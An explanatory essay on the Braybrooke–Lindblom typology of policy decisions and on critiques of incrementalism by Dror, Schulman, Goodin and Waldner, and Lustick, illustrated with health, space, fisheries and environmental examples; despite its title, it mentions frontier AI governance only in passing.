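# Decision contexts by understanding and scale of change: the Braybrooke–Lindblom typology and frontier AI governance

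## The four kinds of decision situation

The Braybrooke–Lindblom typology sorts policy decisions by how well decision-makers understand the matter and how large a change they are making. The philosopher David Braybrooke and the political economist Charles Lindblom published it in 1963 in *A Strategy of Decision*, a book about how governments evaluate policies. Combining the two measures gives four kinds of situation, and a method of deciding that works in one may be useless in another. The book is best known for defending disjointed incrementalism, a method in which officials compare a few options close to present policy, act on one, and correct the result later, with the analysis spread over many participants. Political scientists have argued ever since about where that method stops working. The same question now arises for frontier AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, company rules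 and international arrangements that apply to the most capable AI systems. The answer depends partly on which of the four situations decision-makers face.

### The method officials cannot follow

The typology grew out of a puzzle Lindblom had raised four years earlier. Theorists told officials to decide in a way that hardly any official did. In *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, Lindblom (1959) pictured an administrator making policy on inflation. The administrator first lists and ranks every value at stake, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings. That step alone requires finding out what members of society want and how much of one good they would give up for another. The administrator then lists all possible policies, from strict central control without markets to the removal of every public control, works out what each would do to each value using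 whatever economic theory is available, and picks the best.

Braybrooke and Lindblom called this the synoptic method, because it tries to take in everything at one view. One can write it as a sum. Let v₁(x) stand for the amount of the first value that policy x produces, and w₁ for the weight that value deserves, and so on through all n values. The administrator computes

W(x) = w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x)

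for every possible x and chooses the x with the highest total. The formula is simpler than most real preferences, but it shows what the method demands: all the weights, all the options, and a forecast for each pairing of option and value.

Lindblom (1961), in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, used the United States federal budget to show why nobody can meet the demand. The budget document ran to 2,000 pages and the committee hearings to many thousands more, which is more than anyone can hold in mind. Even an official who had read every page would lack most of the information needed to compare programmes, such as how the economy would respond and what citizens wanted, and some of that information does not exist.

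Lindblom granted that dividing the work helps, since without it nobody could have grasped even the small budgets of earlier decades, but he denied that it removes the limit. Somebody at the top still has to fit the pieces together and deal with whatever could not be divided. The sensible dividing lines shift as conditions change, subordinates slant their reports, and each subcommittee acquires its own goals. He quoted the RAND Corporation economist Charles Hitch's view that the models used in operations research, the mathematical study of practical decisions, captured most of what matters about traffic on the George Washington Bridge but an almost trivial share of what matters in a major foreign-policy decision.

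Better computers might ease that difficulty, but they would do less to help with the other one, which is setting the weights. Elections do not supply the weights, because voting for a candidate does not mean endorsing the candidate's foreign policy, and most budget choices never come up in a campaign. Citizens also disagree about how far a majority should prevail over a minority that cares more. The synoptic method starts by separating means from ends, but even that division varies from person to person. One legislator wants lower taxes for their own sake, while another wants them because they may bring full employment. Lindblom argued that the two can already vote together, and that asking them to settle which is the end and which is the means could destroy their agreement.

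A defender of the synoptic method could accept all this and still treat the method as an ideal that officials should follow as closely as they can. In a reply central to his case, Lindblom argued that making an incomplete survey more complete does not necessarily improve the decision, and may make it worse by further straining overstretched capacities. He offered this as a possibility and asked for research to document it. Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, separates Lindblom's critique of the synoptic method from his argument for small steps, and finds that the critique has held up well because the evidence for the cognitive limits behind it has grown stronger. The argument for small steps has a more mixed record, and flaws in the synoptic method do not prove that small steps work.

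### Two axes and four situations

In 1963 Braybrooke and Lindblom asked which decision-making methods suit which situations, instead of looking for a single best method. Their first axis is understanding, or how well decision-makers know the facts, causes and values that bear on a decision. The second is the scale of change, or how far a decision departs from the status quo. They counted a change as small if it altered something unimportant, or altered something important only a little. Both axes are matters of degree, so the four quadrants have no sharp borders.

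| | Small change | Large change |
|---|---|---|
| **High understanding** | Technical administration: the synoptic method | Revolutionary and utopian decision: no method |
| **Low understanding** | Incremental politics: disjointed incrementalism, among other methods | Crisis and grand opportunity: no settled method |

Technical administration is the kind of situation in which the synoptic method can succeed. Braybrooke and Lindblom include only some administrative and technical decisions in it, those with few options, familiar causes and undisputed aims. Hitch's case of bridge traffic is a fair example.

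Incremental politics covers small changes made by people who cannot foresee all the consequences and cannot agree on what they want. Braybrooke and Lindblom proposed disjointed incrementalism as the method for this quadrant, but did not claim it was the only one.

Braybrooke and Lindblom placed wars, revolutions and sudden openings for reform in the category of crisis and grand opportunity. Governments do act in such situations, sometimes well, but the two knew of no procedure that anyone had worked out and could recommend.

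The remaining quadrant, revolutionary and utopian decision, combines large change with high understanding. Actual revolutions sit in a different quadrant, which makes sense if one separates what happens in a revolution from what its planners believe they are doing. A planner with a complete and correct blueprint for a new society would be making a revolutionary decision in this sense. Braybrooke and Lindblom thought such blueprints were mostly imaginary, so they assigned no method to such decisions.

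### How small steps save knowledge

Disjointed incrementalism has a place in the typology because decision-makers can use it with less knowledge than the synoptic method requires. Lindquist (1988), in *What Do Decision Models Tell Us About Information Use?*, quotes Braybrooke and Lindblom's description of it as "incremental, remedial, serial, reconstructive, and fragmented." Each of these five features lets decision-makers do without some of that knowledge.

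The method is incremental in that it considers only options close to present policy. Officials live with present policy and have a fair idea of what it does, so they need to predict only the difference a change would make. If the sum W above has a hundred terms, and two options differ in their effect on three of them, the other ninety-seven cancel when one total is subtracted from the other, and nobody has to estimate them. The weights also become easier to set. Lindblom observed that policy analysts find it very hard to state how much inflation they would accept for a given fall in unemployment. They can, however, choose between two actual packages that differ slightly in both, because they then need to know the acceptable trade-off between the two only at that point.

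The method is remedial in that decision-makers try to get away from a present problem, so they do not have to describe an ideal. For example, a health minister and her opponents can agree that too many infants are dying in one district even if they never agree on what a healthy society would look like.

"Reconstructive" means that aims and evidence keep changing as the work goes on. Lindblom compared the official to a car buyer who settles on a mixture of speed, status and beauty by choosing among actual cars, rather than fixing the mixture first and then searching for a car that supplies it. The buyer may not even have thought about beauty before seeing the cars. An official who works this way can skip the ranking of values that begins the synoptic method. Officials also learn what they care about from the results, so over time policies and objectives shape each other about equally.

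Officials who treat each decision as one in a series need less of the foresight that the synoptic method requires. They can leave some questions open until they see the results of earlier steps, provided the answers arrive before the next step is due. They usually get to return to a problem, because social problems seldom go away for good.

Lindblom had to defend fragmentation hardest, because users of the method leave out consequences they know to be important, which looks like negligence. His example was a large highway programme. The president's advisers want it for national defence, economic development and congestion relief. They give no thought to the finances of existing toll roads, deaths in car accidents, the homes in the way or church attendance. When the plan reaches Congress, representatives of the toll-road authorities win amendments. Other interests approach the officials who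 carry out the programme. Years later, churchmen notice that people go driving on Sundays and look for ways to bring them back, perhaps without ever connecting the lower attendance with the roads.

Lindblom calls this process partisan mutual adjustment. Participants with different aims respond to one another through argument, bargaining, deference or simple reaction, and their responses coordinate policy without anyone understanding the whole situation. They do not need common values, since members of a group can support a sales tax for contradictory reasons.

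The highway story is less reassuring than Lindblom intended. The churchmen can still do something about Sunday driving, but a family whose house stood in the road's path has already lost it. Some interests also never organise. *Assessing incrementalism* (Pal, 2011) recounts how Lindblom came to believe that business elites dominate the process and dull ordinary citizens' thinking. This undercuts the assumption that every important value has someone to protect it. Whether later decisions repair such harms in time depends on conditions that Yehezkel Dror, Paul Schulman and Ian Lustick later examined.

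### Why most democratic policy landed in incremental politics

Braybrooke and Lindblom thought that democracies make most of their policy in the quadrant of small change and low understanding. They reached this view partly by elimination, since the matters that a government understands well enough for a full calculation tend to be minor, and wars and revolutions are rare. They also argued that parties in a stable democracy compete for votes while agreeing on fundamentals, so their policies differ only by increments. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, whom Lindquist quotes, found that small changes have similar advantages in budgeting, where keeping to last year's agreements takes less time and strains relations less than reviewing everything each year.

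The need for consent also favors small changes. Lindblom suggested in 1961 that each group in a democracy can demand concessions in return for its support, and that the others often find these worth granting. A proposal that departs far from present policy disturbs more groups and so is harder to pass. He acknowledged that the results were not always fair and that such bargaining could turn into blackmail, as perhaps it had in the resistance to desegregation.

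The claim that most policy falls in incremental politics has not held up well as a description of what governments do. Its strongest evidence came from budget studies. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) report that critics found faults in both the models and the measures behind those studies, and judge that the incremental model did not survive as an account of policy choice. Pal adds that Lindblom had generalised from the United States in a period of unusual agreement on values. These objections do not affect the quadrants themselves, since a classification does not depend on how many cases fall into each class.

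Pal also argues that ignorance alone does not make anyone cautious. A politician may know little about a banking crisis, want to look decisive, believe that the whole system is at risk and face few institutional checks. Pal expects such a politician to gamble on a large measure about as readily as on a small one. Low understanding therefore does not determine the scale of change, the typology's other dimension. In Lindblom's account, competing interests kept the steps small, and where those interests are absent, the same ignorance can lead to large changes.

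### One ministry, four decisions

A single organisation can face all four situations in the same year. A health ministry, for example, might have to decide how many doses of a long-used tetanus vaccine to keep in its depots each quarter. It knows from decades of records how demand varies. Each unused dose expires at a loss of $4, and each dose it is short costs an extra $16 to fly in. The ministry should keep adding doses while the chance of needing the next one, times $16, exceeds the chance of wasting it, times $4. These amounts are equal when the chance of need is one in five, so the best stock covers demand in 80 percent of quarters. This decision is technical administration because the ministry can include everything that matters in one calculation and compare every option.

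The ministry also wants patients to pay more for prescriptions. It cannot predict how many people will go without medicine as a result, or how that will affect hospital admissions in five years, and ministers disagree about who should pay for illness. So it raises the charge from $5 to $6, exempts some of the chronically ill, and watches what happens. When pharmacies report that fewer people are collecting asthma inhalers and a patients' group protests, the ministry widens the exemption. This is an example of incremental politics, because the ministry adjusts its policy in small steps without settling what share of health care should be paid for privately.

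A new respiratory virus reaches the country. The first counts cannot show whether it kills one in a hundred infected people or one in two thousand, because nobody knows how many mild cases have gone unnoticed. The ministry has days to decide whether to close every school, which would be a large change. It can ask experts and look up past epidemics, but it has no method for weighing what it learns. A grand opportunity would put the ministry in a similar position. If a coalition that will last for one session offers the votes for universal insurance, the ministry has to design a vast scheme in weeks or let the chance go.

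The ministry would be in the last quadrant, revolutionary and utopian decision-making, if it replaced every insurer, hospital contract and doctor's fee with one national service on a single day, following a plan that correctly forecast costs, staffing and patients' behaviour. Ministries do not have such plans, so one that made the change anyway would be in the quadrant of crisis and grand opportunity, and not knowing this would leave it worse off.

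Large, well-understood changes do happen occasionally, which is why this kind of situation is only "mostly imaginary". Sweden moved all its road traffic from the left side to the right in one night in September 1967, after years of preparation. It could hardly have made the change gradually, because drivers sharing a road have to keep to the same side.

### What the axes leave unclear

Many real cases are harder to place than these four, largely because "change" can refer to a policy step, its effects, or the conditions around it. Requiring producers to add iodine to table salt alters one line of the food regulations, but can prevent goitre across a population and intellectual impairment in its children. Merging two ministries can move thousands of staff without patients noticing any difference. A ministry that keeps all its rules the same during an epidemic has taken no step, although conditions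 around it are changing fast.

Braybrooke and Lindblom's axis concerns the change that a decision makes, including both the step itself and its effects. Where the two differ in scale, one has to say which is meant. The pace of events is better kept off the axis and treated as one of the conditions on which the success of small steps depends. An observer who measured scale by pace would class the whole epidemic as large change, whatever the government did, and might class all of frontier AI the same way. Another observer, who had the same facts on the same day but measured the legal step, could call a one-page reporting rule for AI developers a small change. The two could argue for a long time before noticing that they were measuring different things.

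Any measure of change also needs a time period. An infection that doubles every three days grows by about 26 percent in a day and about a thousandfold in a month. Policy changes accumulate in the same way, as Lindblom stressed in his 1979 article *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through*. He placed the size of policy steps on a continuum, with no natural point at which small becomes large, and argued that a rapid series of small steps can transform a society sooner than occasional big steps can. Hayes, in *Incrementalism and Public Policy-Making*, reads Lindblom as holding that major change, if it happens at all, happens mainly through this accumulation. So "incremental" need not mean slow or conservative, and a programme that changes little each month can produce a large change over a decade. For a theory about correcting mistakes, the sensible period seems to be the time until decision-makers can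 next look at the results and change course, which would make a year of small steps that nobody can interrupt one large step.

The 1979 article distinguished the size of a policy change from the style of analysis behind it, since "incremental" had been used for both. A government can study every option, including radical ones, and then make a small change, or it can compare only two familiar proposals and make a large one. The typology's scale-of-change axis measures only the size of the change.

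One solution is to define incremental change by its regularity instead of its size, as *On Change* (Dempster and Wildavsky, 1979) does for budgeting. By this definition, an agency whose appropriation rises by 12 percent every year has an incremental budget, even though the money more than triples in ten years. An agency that gains 2 percent a year and then loses 5 percent has a non-incremental budget, even though the changes are smaller. The definition suited Dempster and Wildavsky's purpose, which was to find when the budget process itself had changed, and they accepted that other purposes call for other definitions. It suits the typology less well, because last year's experience helps predict regular change, and predictability belongs with understanding. Their measure therefore draws on both of the axes that Braybrooke and Lindblom had tried to keep separate.

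The size of a change and knowledge of its consequences were linked from the start. Ten years before *A Strategy of Decision*, Lindblom and the political scientist Robert Dahl had defined incrementalism, in a passage Pal quotes, to include large adjustments as well, so long as people knew about as much about their consequences as about those of existing arrangements. On that definition, small steps are preferable because people can tell roughly where they lead. The 1963 typology made size and knowledge separate axes, but they are still related in practice, so the scale of a change usually gives some indication of how well people understand it. The further a proposal departs from anything people have tried, the less experience they have to judge it by, which is why so few cases fall under revolutionary and utopian decision.

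Lindquist uses a more political measure of scale. He asks how much of the agreed basis of a policy a decision opens to dispute, and how many people it draws in. A few officials handle routine matters. An incremental issue brings in those with a stake in it, while a fundamental one opens the core principles to dispute and attracts everyone who might be affected. This measure is observable, but it can differ sharply from the size of a decision's effects. Adding iodine to salt, for example, might pass as routine despite its large effects. Braybrooke returned to the subject of scale in a 1985 article, *Scale, Combination, Opposition*, which he presented as a rethinking of incrementalism.

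"Low understanding" is also ambiguous, since it can describe officials who do not know what a policy will do or officials who know but cannot rank the results. Lindblom treated complexity and disagreement about values as separate difficulties in 1961, and the 1963 book gave reasons of both kinds for working by increments. Pal's list of these reasons includes limited intellect, limited knowledge, and the impossibility of constructing a consistent welfare function, the W(x) of the synoptic method. Hayes treats disagreement over objectives and an inadequate knowledge base as separate obstacles, and built a version of the typology on the difference.

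Knowing what people value is also different from getting them to agree. Suppose trials had established exactly how many overdose deaths a supervised injection room prevents. Residents who believe the state should never provide a place for illegal drug use would still oppose it. The ministry would know why, but there would be no agreed weights for comparing the deaths prevented with that objection. A single official with clear priorities could apply the synoptic method here, but a legislature could not.

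Agreement on values therefore has to count towards understanding whenever a decision is collective, though it helps to record it separately. More trials would help a ministry that could not predict overdoses, but they would do little for one whose voters had read the results and still objected.

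## When small steps work: the conditions of Dror, Schulman and Lustick

The typology matches disjointed incrementalism to decisions that combine small change with low understanding. Officials can use the method faithfully in that quadrant and still do badly, because their steps lead in a poor direction or produce results that nobody can interpret in time. Between 1964 and 1980, several critics tried to identify what other conditions small steps need to work. Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli political scientist, considered the state of present policy and the pace of events. Paul Schulman studied a project that had no useful small version. Robert Goodin and Ilmar Waldner asked how officials can tell what a trial has taught them, and Ian Lustick argued that the limits of the method follow from Lindblom's own case for it.

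### Dror's three conditions

In *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?* (1964), Dror argued that making policy in small steps is adequate only when three conditions are all met. Present policy must produce mostly satisfactory results, so that marginal improvements are enough. The problems must stay much the same over time, and so must the means available for dealing with them.

The two conditions of continuity keep officials' experience of present policy useful. Suppose a health ministry has run tuberculosis sanatoria for forty years and knows what another hundred beds will cost and how many patients they will help. Then effective drugs arrive, as they did in the 1940s and early 1950s, and most patients no longer need the beds. The disease is the same and the ministry's knowledge of sanatoria is still correct, but the choice between 5 and 10 percent more beds no longer matters. Experience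 also becomes less useful when the problem changes. A ministry's experience with childhood infections teaches it little about heart disease in an ageing population.

The requirement of satisfactory results is different because it depends on what a government can accept, regardless of what it knows. A district with 1,000 births a year might have 80 infant deaths when its government considers 20 tolerable. If each year's measures prevent two more deaths a year, the district needs thirty years to reach the target. Every step is an improvement and nobody makes a mistake, but almost 900 more infants die over those years than would have died at the target rate. The government therefore has reason to gamble on a larger change that it understands less well.

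Dror's condition is also easier to meet than it sounds, because he meant that results must satisfy policy makers and the social groups on which they depend. If the families in the district have no influence, the ministry can find its results quite satisfactory even if the families do not. The condition seems right as a prediction of when governments will keep to small steps, but if it is to guide when they should, the results need to be judged by people less insulated from them.

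With the word "inertia" in his title, Dror also accused Lindblom of giving officials a respectable reason to change little. *Assessing incrementalism* recounts that Dror thought innovative policy could not rely on incrementalism, while many industrialised states were stressing innovation. In later work he treated decisions in crises as a normal part of policy making. If he was right, more decisions fall in Braybrooke and Lindblom's quadrant of crisis and grand opportunity, for which they had no method, than they supposed.

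Lindblom (1964) replied to Dror in the same journal with a two-page paper, *Contexts for Change and Strategy*. Its title refers to the question the typology had raised a year earlier, which strategy suits which context. Lindblom and Dror disagreed about this less than Dror's title implies. Braybrooke and Lindblom had never recommended small steps for wars or revolutions, and Dror did not deny that a democracy with stable problems and tolerable policies can improve those policies by degrees. They still disagreed about how much of ordinary government meets Dror's conditions, and Dror doubted that the important problems of the time did.

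Lindblom's later point about rapid small steps also bears on the charge of conservatism, but it answers the complaint that small steps are slow only where results also come quickly and clearly. In the district with 80 deaths, a step every quarter instead of every year would cut the wait from thirty years to seven and a half. But the officials would have to judge each step on three months of births. About 250 children are born in a quarter and about 20 of them die, a number that varies by about four through chance alone. One step changes the expected number by half a death, so the ministry could keep to the schedule but would learn almost nothing from one step before it took the next.

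### A project with no small version

Dror's argument allows for incrementalism when present policy is good enough and conditions are stable. In *Nonincremental Policy Making*, Schulman (1975) argued that even then it fails for some policies, because they are indivisible. He observed that most policy studies assumed governments hand out benefits piecemeal, in proportion to the power of those who want them or the publicity their needs receive. Indivisible policies, he argued, cannot be supplied this way, and he used manned space exploration as his case.

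A rocket that reaches nine-tenths of the speed needed for orbit puts nothing in orbit. In the simplest version of the idea, a programme yields no benefit until spending reaches some minimum m, and a large benefit after that. Suppose m is $20 billion and officials consider the budget in steps of $1 billion, comparing each level only with the next. Each of the first nineteen steps adds a cost and no return. These comparisons are correct, but an official who followed them would never start the programme, or would cancel it after a few years for lack of results, even if the completed project were worth several times its price. To see that value, officials have to compare spending nothing with spending the full $20 billion.

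Indivisibility also undermines the bargaining that Lindblom relied on. Legislators who disagree over a road budget of $10 billion can settle at $7 billion and build fewer roads. If they settle a dispute over a moon landing by funding 70 percent of it, supporters get no landing and opponents have still spent most of the money.

The American programme fits this description in several respects. In April 1961 President Kennedy asked for a space project that promised dramatic results and that the United States could win, and in May he committed the country to landing a man on the Moon within the decade. By 1966 NASA received more than 4 percent of federal spending. In 1970, within about a year of the first landing, it cancelled three later ones, and by 1975 its share of spending had fallen to about 1 percent. Schulman followed public support for the Apollo lunar programme through the polls of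 the 1960s and examined the search for a goal to succeed it. He compared the programme with self-reinforcing processes such as urban decay, in which residents who leave give others a reason to do the same. Such a programme grows while success attracts money and talent, then shrinks as each cut makes the next one easier. It has trouble staying at the moderate size that incremental budgeting would normally produce.

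The engineers, however, worked in steps. NASA flew one-man Mercury missions, then two-man Gemini missions on which crews practised docking in orbit, and it sent astronauts around the Moon before attempting a landing. After a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts in January 1967, NASA redesigned the capsule before flying another crew. The political commitment had to be large and early, but the technical work proceeded by trial, feedback and correction. Schulman's case is therefore stronger evidence against incremental funding and aims than against learning in stages.

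The minimum scale also depends on the goal. Weather satellites and unmanned probes are useful on their own, so a programme meant only to increase knowledge of space could have been almost any size. Kennedy's choice of a moon landing as the goal made the smaller programmes nearly worthless by comparison. Lindblom's official, who adjusts aims to the means at hand, would probably have chosen satellites, and a supporter of the method could call that good sense. The objection has more force where no one chose the threshold. Measles spreads so easily that a country has to immunise around 95 percent of its population to eliminate it, and ministries cannot negotiate a lower figure.

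### Results that mislead

Officials might work around a threshold if they knew where it was. Goodin and Waldner, in *Thinking Big, Thinking Small, and Not Thinking at All* (1979), challenged the idea that trial and error could replace this knowledge. To adjust sensibly after a trial, an official has to know which results to look for, how long they take to appear and what would have happened otherwise. This knowledge is theory, even if nobody writes it down. Goodin and Waldner used two patterns of cause and effect to show what goes wrong without it.

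A threshold effect is a result that appears only once a cause passes some level, so smaller steps give no sign of it. Consider a subsidy for electric buses in a city where drivers will give up their cars only if a bus comes at least every eight minutes. The city raises the frequency from every thirty minutes to every twenty, sees no change in car traffic and drops the plan. Let one hypothesis be that buses never replace cars and the other that they do so at eight minutes. Both predict no change at twenty. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the hypotheses after the trial are

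odds after = odds before × P(no change | threshold at eight minutes) / P(no change | no effect ever)

Both probabilities equal 1, so the odds don't change, and the city learned nothing from the trial about whether frequent buses would work. The city mistakenly treated the trial as a failed test. It could have avoided this mistake only with a theory of why people choose cars.

Harmful thresholds are more dangerous, because the steps before them look like successes. Many shallow lakes stay clear for years while farms drain more and more phosphorus into them, then turn green and murky within a season or two. Until then, a regulator who allowed a little more each year could point to a long record of harmless increases. Cutting phosphorus back to the previous year's level usually does not clear the water, because the plants that kept it clear have died and the lake recovers only at a far lower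 level.

A sleeper effect is a result that appears long after its cause, so early feedback is misleading. From the 1940s, American doctors prescribed the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. The mothers seemed to tolerate it, and their babies looked healthy. In 1971, researchers linked the drug to a rare vaginal cancer in the women's daughters, who were then in their teens and early twenties. For more than twenty years, doctors who watched their patients carefully and adjusted the dose would have seen no reason to stop prescribing it. More frequent checks on newborns would not have helped, because the cancers had not yet appeared.

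A delay of only a few years in seeing results can do great damage if the steps continue meanwhile. Suppose a government raises a fishing quota by 5 percent a year, and fish take six years to grow large enough to catch. By the time the first increase shows up as a shortage of young adult fish, the government has taken six steps based on results that reflected conditions before the first, and the quota is 34 percent above its starting level.

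Ordinary statistical noise makes the same trouble without any strange pattern of causes. To detect a change of size δ in an outcome whose standard deviation is σ, at the usual scientific standards, an analyst needs roughly

n ≈ 15.7 σ² / δ²

observations before the change and as many after it. Halving the step, where the effect shrinks in proportion, quadruples the number needed. In the district with 80 infant deaths per thousand, detecting one year's improvement of two per thousand would take nearly 300,000 births on each side of the change, or about three centuries of births at the district's rate. A step ten times as large would show up in under 3,000 births, which is about three years. Lindblom recommended small steps partly because officials can learn from them, but the smaller a step is, the less it teaches. A ministry can escape by trying the same step in hundreds of districts, though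 it then needs a central office to design the trial and collect the results.

Lindblom could answer the charge that he did without theory. In 1953 he and Robert Dahl had written that a successful policy maker works with a good theory that is "inexplicit, inarticulate, and mostly unconscious" (quoted in *Assessing incrementalism*). He developed this idea in his later account of officials. Travelwest's *No. 94 Incrementalism (or muddling through)*, a summary of his work for transport planners, describes how an official knows past sequences of policy intimately while outsiders do not, so each can find the other's thinking puzzling. An experienced official may sense, without being able to cite a study, that six months is too soon to judge a prison reform.

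This answer works for familiar causes, but unwritten theory comes from experience, and officials cannot learn from experience about a threshold that nobody has crossed or a delayed effect that has not yet appeared. Years without incident would make the lake regulator more confident while the danger was growing. Goodin and Waldner's argument therefore applies most strongly to new technologies and new problems, where officials have few past sequences to draw on. Even there, it does not require the complete theory that the synoptic method demands. A biologist could have told the regulator that phosphorus can push a lake past a threshold, without ranking society's values or listing every possible policy, and knowing this would have been enough to make the regulator suspicious of a good record.

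### Lustick and the logic of muddling through

Lustick (1980) argued from Lindblom's own reasoning, whereas the earlier critics had objected from outside it. *Explaining the Variable Utility of Disjointed Incrementalism* starts from the common view among organisation theorists that organisations facing complex and uncertain surroundings do best to decentralise, decide by disjointed increments and let something like a market coordinate the results. Lustick presented four conditions that make this approach relatively less useful, and argued that all four were implicit in the logic of muddling through. He used them to explain and predict why fairly centralised and planned organisations develop in certain complex environments.

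The theorists Lustick had in mind treated a problem's complexity as most of the case for small, decentralised steps. Lustick's argument means that one also has to ask what sort of complexity it is. No single person fully understands a city's food supply or a nuclear reactor. Thousands of grocers can run the food supply by reacting to one another, but no one would let thousands of independent operators each adjust one valve of a reactor.

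One can derive such limits directly from Lindblom's premises by asking what must be true for each part of his method to work. The five answers in the table come from those premises and the cases above, and are not a restatement of Lustick's four propositions.

| What the official does | What has to be true | A case where it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts only the difference from present policy | Nearby policies have similar effects | A clear lake close to turning murky |
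| Leaves questions open until results come in | The results arrive before the next step | A drug that harms the next generation |
| Corrects mistakes later | The mistake is survivable and repairable | A fish stock that does not recover |
| Leaves some consequences to others | Someone else notices them and has the power to act | Harm to people who are not yet born |
| Works on one part of a problem | The parts affect one another only weakly | Towns that raise their flood walls one by one |

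The flood walls show how sensible steps can add up to a bad policy without anyone making an error. A town upstream raises its wall by half a metre and stays dry. The water it kept out flows on to the next town, which floods more often and raises its own wall, and the same thing happens to towns further down the river. This is partisan mutual adjustment just as Lindblom described it, with each town responding to the others. Everyone pays for higher walls, but who gets flooded does not change much. The towns might do better to flood some farmland upstream on purpose, but no single town can choose that option, and it is far from present policy.

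Correcting a policy after the fact also requires that its damage can be undone, even when the first loss is small. In 1992 Canada closed its northern cod fishery, once among the richest in the world, expecting the closure to last two years. It did not reopen the fishery to commercial boats until 2024. The yearly quota decisions had been reversible, since any minister could have cut the quotas, but the cod did not recover as expected once the fishing stopped.

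Dividing a dangerous change into small steps makes it safer only if the early steps give warning of what lies ahead, or if a small mistake does much less harm, in proportion to its size, than a large one. Otherwise, small steps only spread the same risk over a longer period. For example, if each of a hundred steps carries an independent 1 percent chance of irreparable disaster, the chance of disaster along the way is about 63 percent (1 − 0.99^100), so a single leap with a 40 percent chance of disaster would be safer.

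### Relative usefulness

Lustick's claim is a relative one, which is easily missed when people cite the conditions as a test that small steps either pass or fail. A failed condition reduces the advantage of incrementalism over the alternatives, but it does not establish that any of them works.

Suppose we could score methods by their results. On an easy problem, small steps score 70 points and a central plan scores 40. On a problem with long delays, small steps score 30 and the plan scores 20, because the planners cannot see the delayed effects either. The advantage of small steps has shrunk from 30 points to 10, so their relative usefulness has fallen, but they are still the better choice. With different numbers, the plan could score higher. Comparing the two requires examining the plan as closely as the small steps, which critics of incrementalism have often neglected to do.

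The same failed condition can hurt both methods. A hidden threshold misleads an official who tries small doses, and it also makes the forecasts wrong for a planner who assumes that effects grow in proportion to causes. The planner's error may even be larger, because a large policy crosses the threshold all at once. A minimum scale, by contrast, handicaps only small steps. Strong connections between the parts of a problem are an intermediate case, because they are a reason to have a central authority, as on the river, but also make its calculations harder.

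The strategy Lustick criticised is also a package whose parts can be used separately. A central agency can proceed by small steps, and a decentralised market can produce a sudden large change, as when thousands of depositors withdraw their money in a week. The failure of one part is therefore no reason to give up the rest. The river towns need a common authority, but it could still change the flood plan a little at a time and learn from each season. Bendor found that Lindblom's strategy as a whole has nearly disappeared from scholarship, while its main components (searching near the present position, adapting repeatedly and using many minds) are flourishing in computer science and operations research. Researchers in those fields often combine them with the synoptic method's rule of choosing the best option found.

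Explaining why central organisations develop also doesn't show that they perform better. Lustick used his conditions to predict where relatively centralised organisations would appear. That prediction could be correct because such organisations solve problems that scattered decision-makers cannot, but it could just as well be correct because a crisis frightens people into obeying a central office, or because an office that has obtained power tends to keep it. An organisation's evolution supports a claim about its usefulness only if something removes the organisations that do badly, as competition may do with firms but seldom does with ministries.

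### Continuity, feedback and tolerance for error

In this debate, the conditions for small steps to work can be summarized as continuity, feedback and tolerance for error. Continuity means that problems and the effects of acting on them change gradually enough for experience to guide the next step. Feedback has to arrive in an understandable form before that step is due. Tolerance for error means that a government can survive a wrong step and correct it without unacceptable harm.

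These are not Lustick's words for his four conditions, and not all of the ideas originated with him. Dror had made continuity in problems and in means two of his three conditions sixteen years earlier. Goodin and Waldner had explained why feedback can mislead even when it arrives. Tolerance for error was part of Lindblom's method from the start, because the method relies on having a later chance to correct mistakes.

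Continuity can mean two different things. Dror was concerned with change over time, as when new drugs made sanatoria obsolete. A threshold is instead a break in the relation between the size of an action and the size of its effect, and it can exist even when nothing else changes. The lake stayed the same from year to year and the phosphorus rose smoothly, so an observer who checked only for Dror's kind of continuity would have found no problem. Conversely, a technology can improve very quickly while its effects remain proportional to its use. Past steps then still provide some evidence about future ones, though for a shorter time.

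The summary also omits three conditions. One is Dror's requirement that present policy be tolerable, without which the thirty-year improvement in infant deaths would count as a success. Another is Schulman's minimum scale. A half-funded moon programme can give clear feedback at a bearable cost and still be useless. The third is Lindblom's assumption that every important interest has a watchdog. If some interests have none, a ministry may receive feedback only from the people it already listens to.

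The conditions can also conflict. Smaller steps make errors easier to tolerate, but a step must be large enough to have a visible effect if a government is to learn from it. Giving a new medicine to fifty volunteers limits the harm it can do, but is unlikely to reveal a side effect that occurs in one patient in a thousand. Even with three thousand patients, there is about a 5 percent chance of seeing no case, assuming the risk is independent from patient to patient. Drug regulators therefore enlarge trials in phases and continue to monitor medicines after approval. They can do so because they control the size of each trial. A government cannot start small and expand in this way if its steps take effect across a whole country at once.

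Argument alone cannot settle how much less well small steps work when each condition fails. In *A Model of Muddling Through*, Bendor (1995) complained that the debate had been frustratingly inconclusive and built a formal model. Knott, Miller and Verkuilen (2003) used experiments in *Adaptive incrementalism and complexity*.

### The defenders' reply

By the early 1990s, one of the standard criticisms of incrementalism was that it applies only within a narrow range. *Assessing incrementalism* places Weiss and Woodhouse's 1992 defence among the attempts to rebut the main objections. Weiss and Woodhouse discussed this criticism together with three others: that incrementalism lacks goals, favours the status quo and has no use for analysis. They doubted that any of the four was sound. They also thought that scholars had spent their effort on the wrong question, since no one had made a sustained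 attempt to explain how practitioners could become better incrementalists.

Lustick's claim is comparative, which gives defenders of small steps a good part of their case. If small steps do badly where effects are delayed and causes obscure, but every other method does badly there too, then small steps work wherever competent government is possible. *Lindblom's lament* accepts that Lindblom had some justification for saying, by 1979, that most policy problems leave no alternative to disjointed incrementalism. Delayed side effects don't make the synoptic method any easier to follow. A planner in 1950 who had surveyed every known consequence of diethylstilbestrol would not have found the cancers it caused.

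The reply is much weaker where the difficulty is specific to small steps. Apollo reached the Moon through a large early commitment, and a country that must vaccinate 95 percent of its people can aim for that from the start. Neither case required the complete survey that Lindblom thought impossible, so his critique of the synoptic method does not show that these goals were unachievable. The defenders can reply that such cases are few, and perhaps they are, but they would then be accepting that small steps work only in a limited range of cases.

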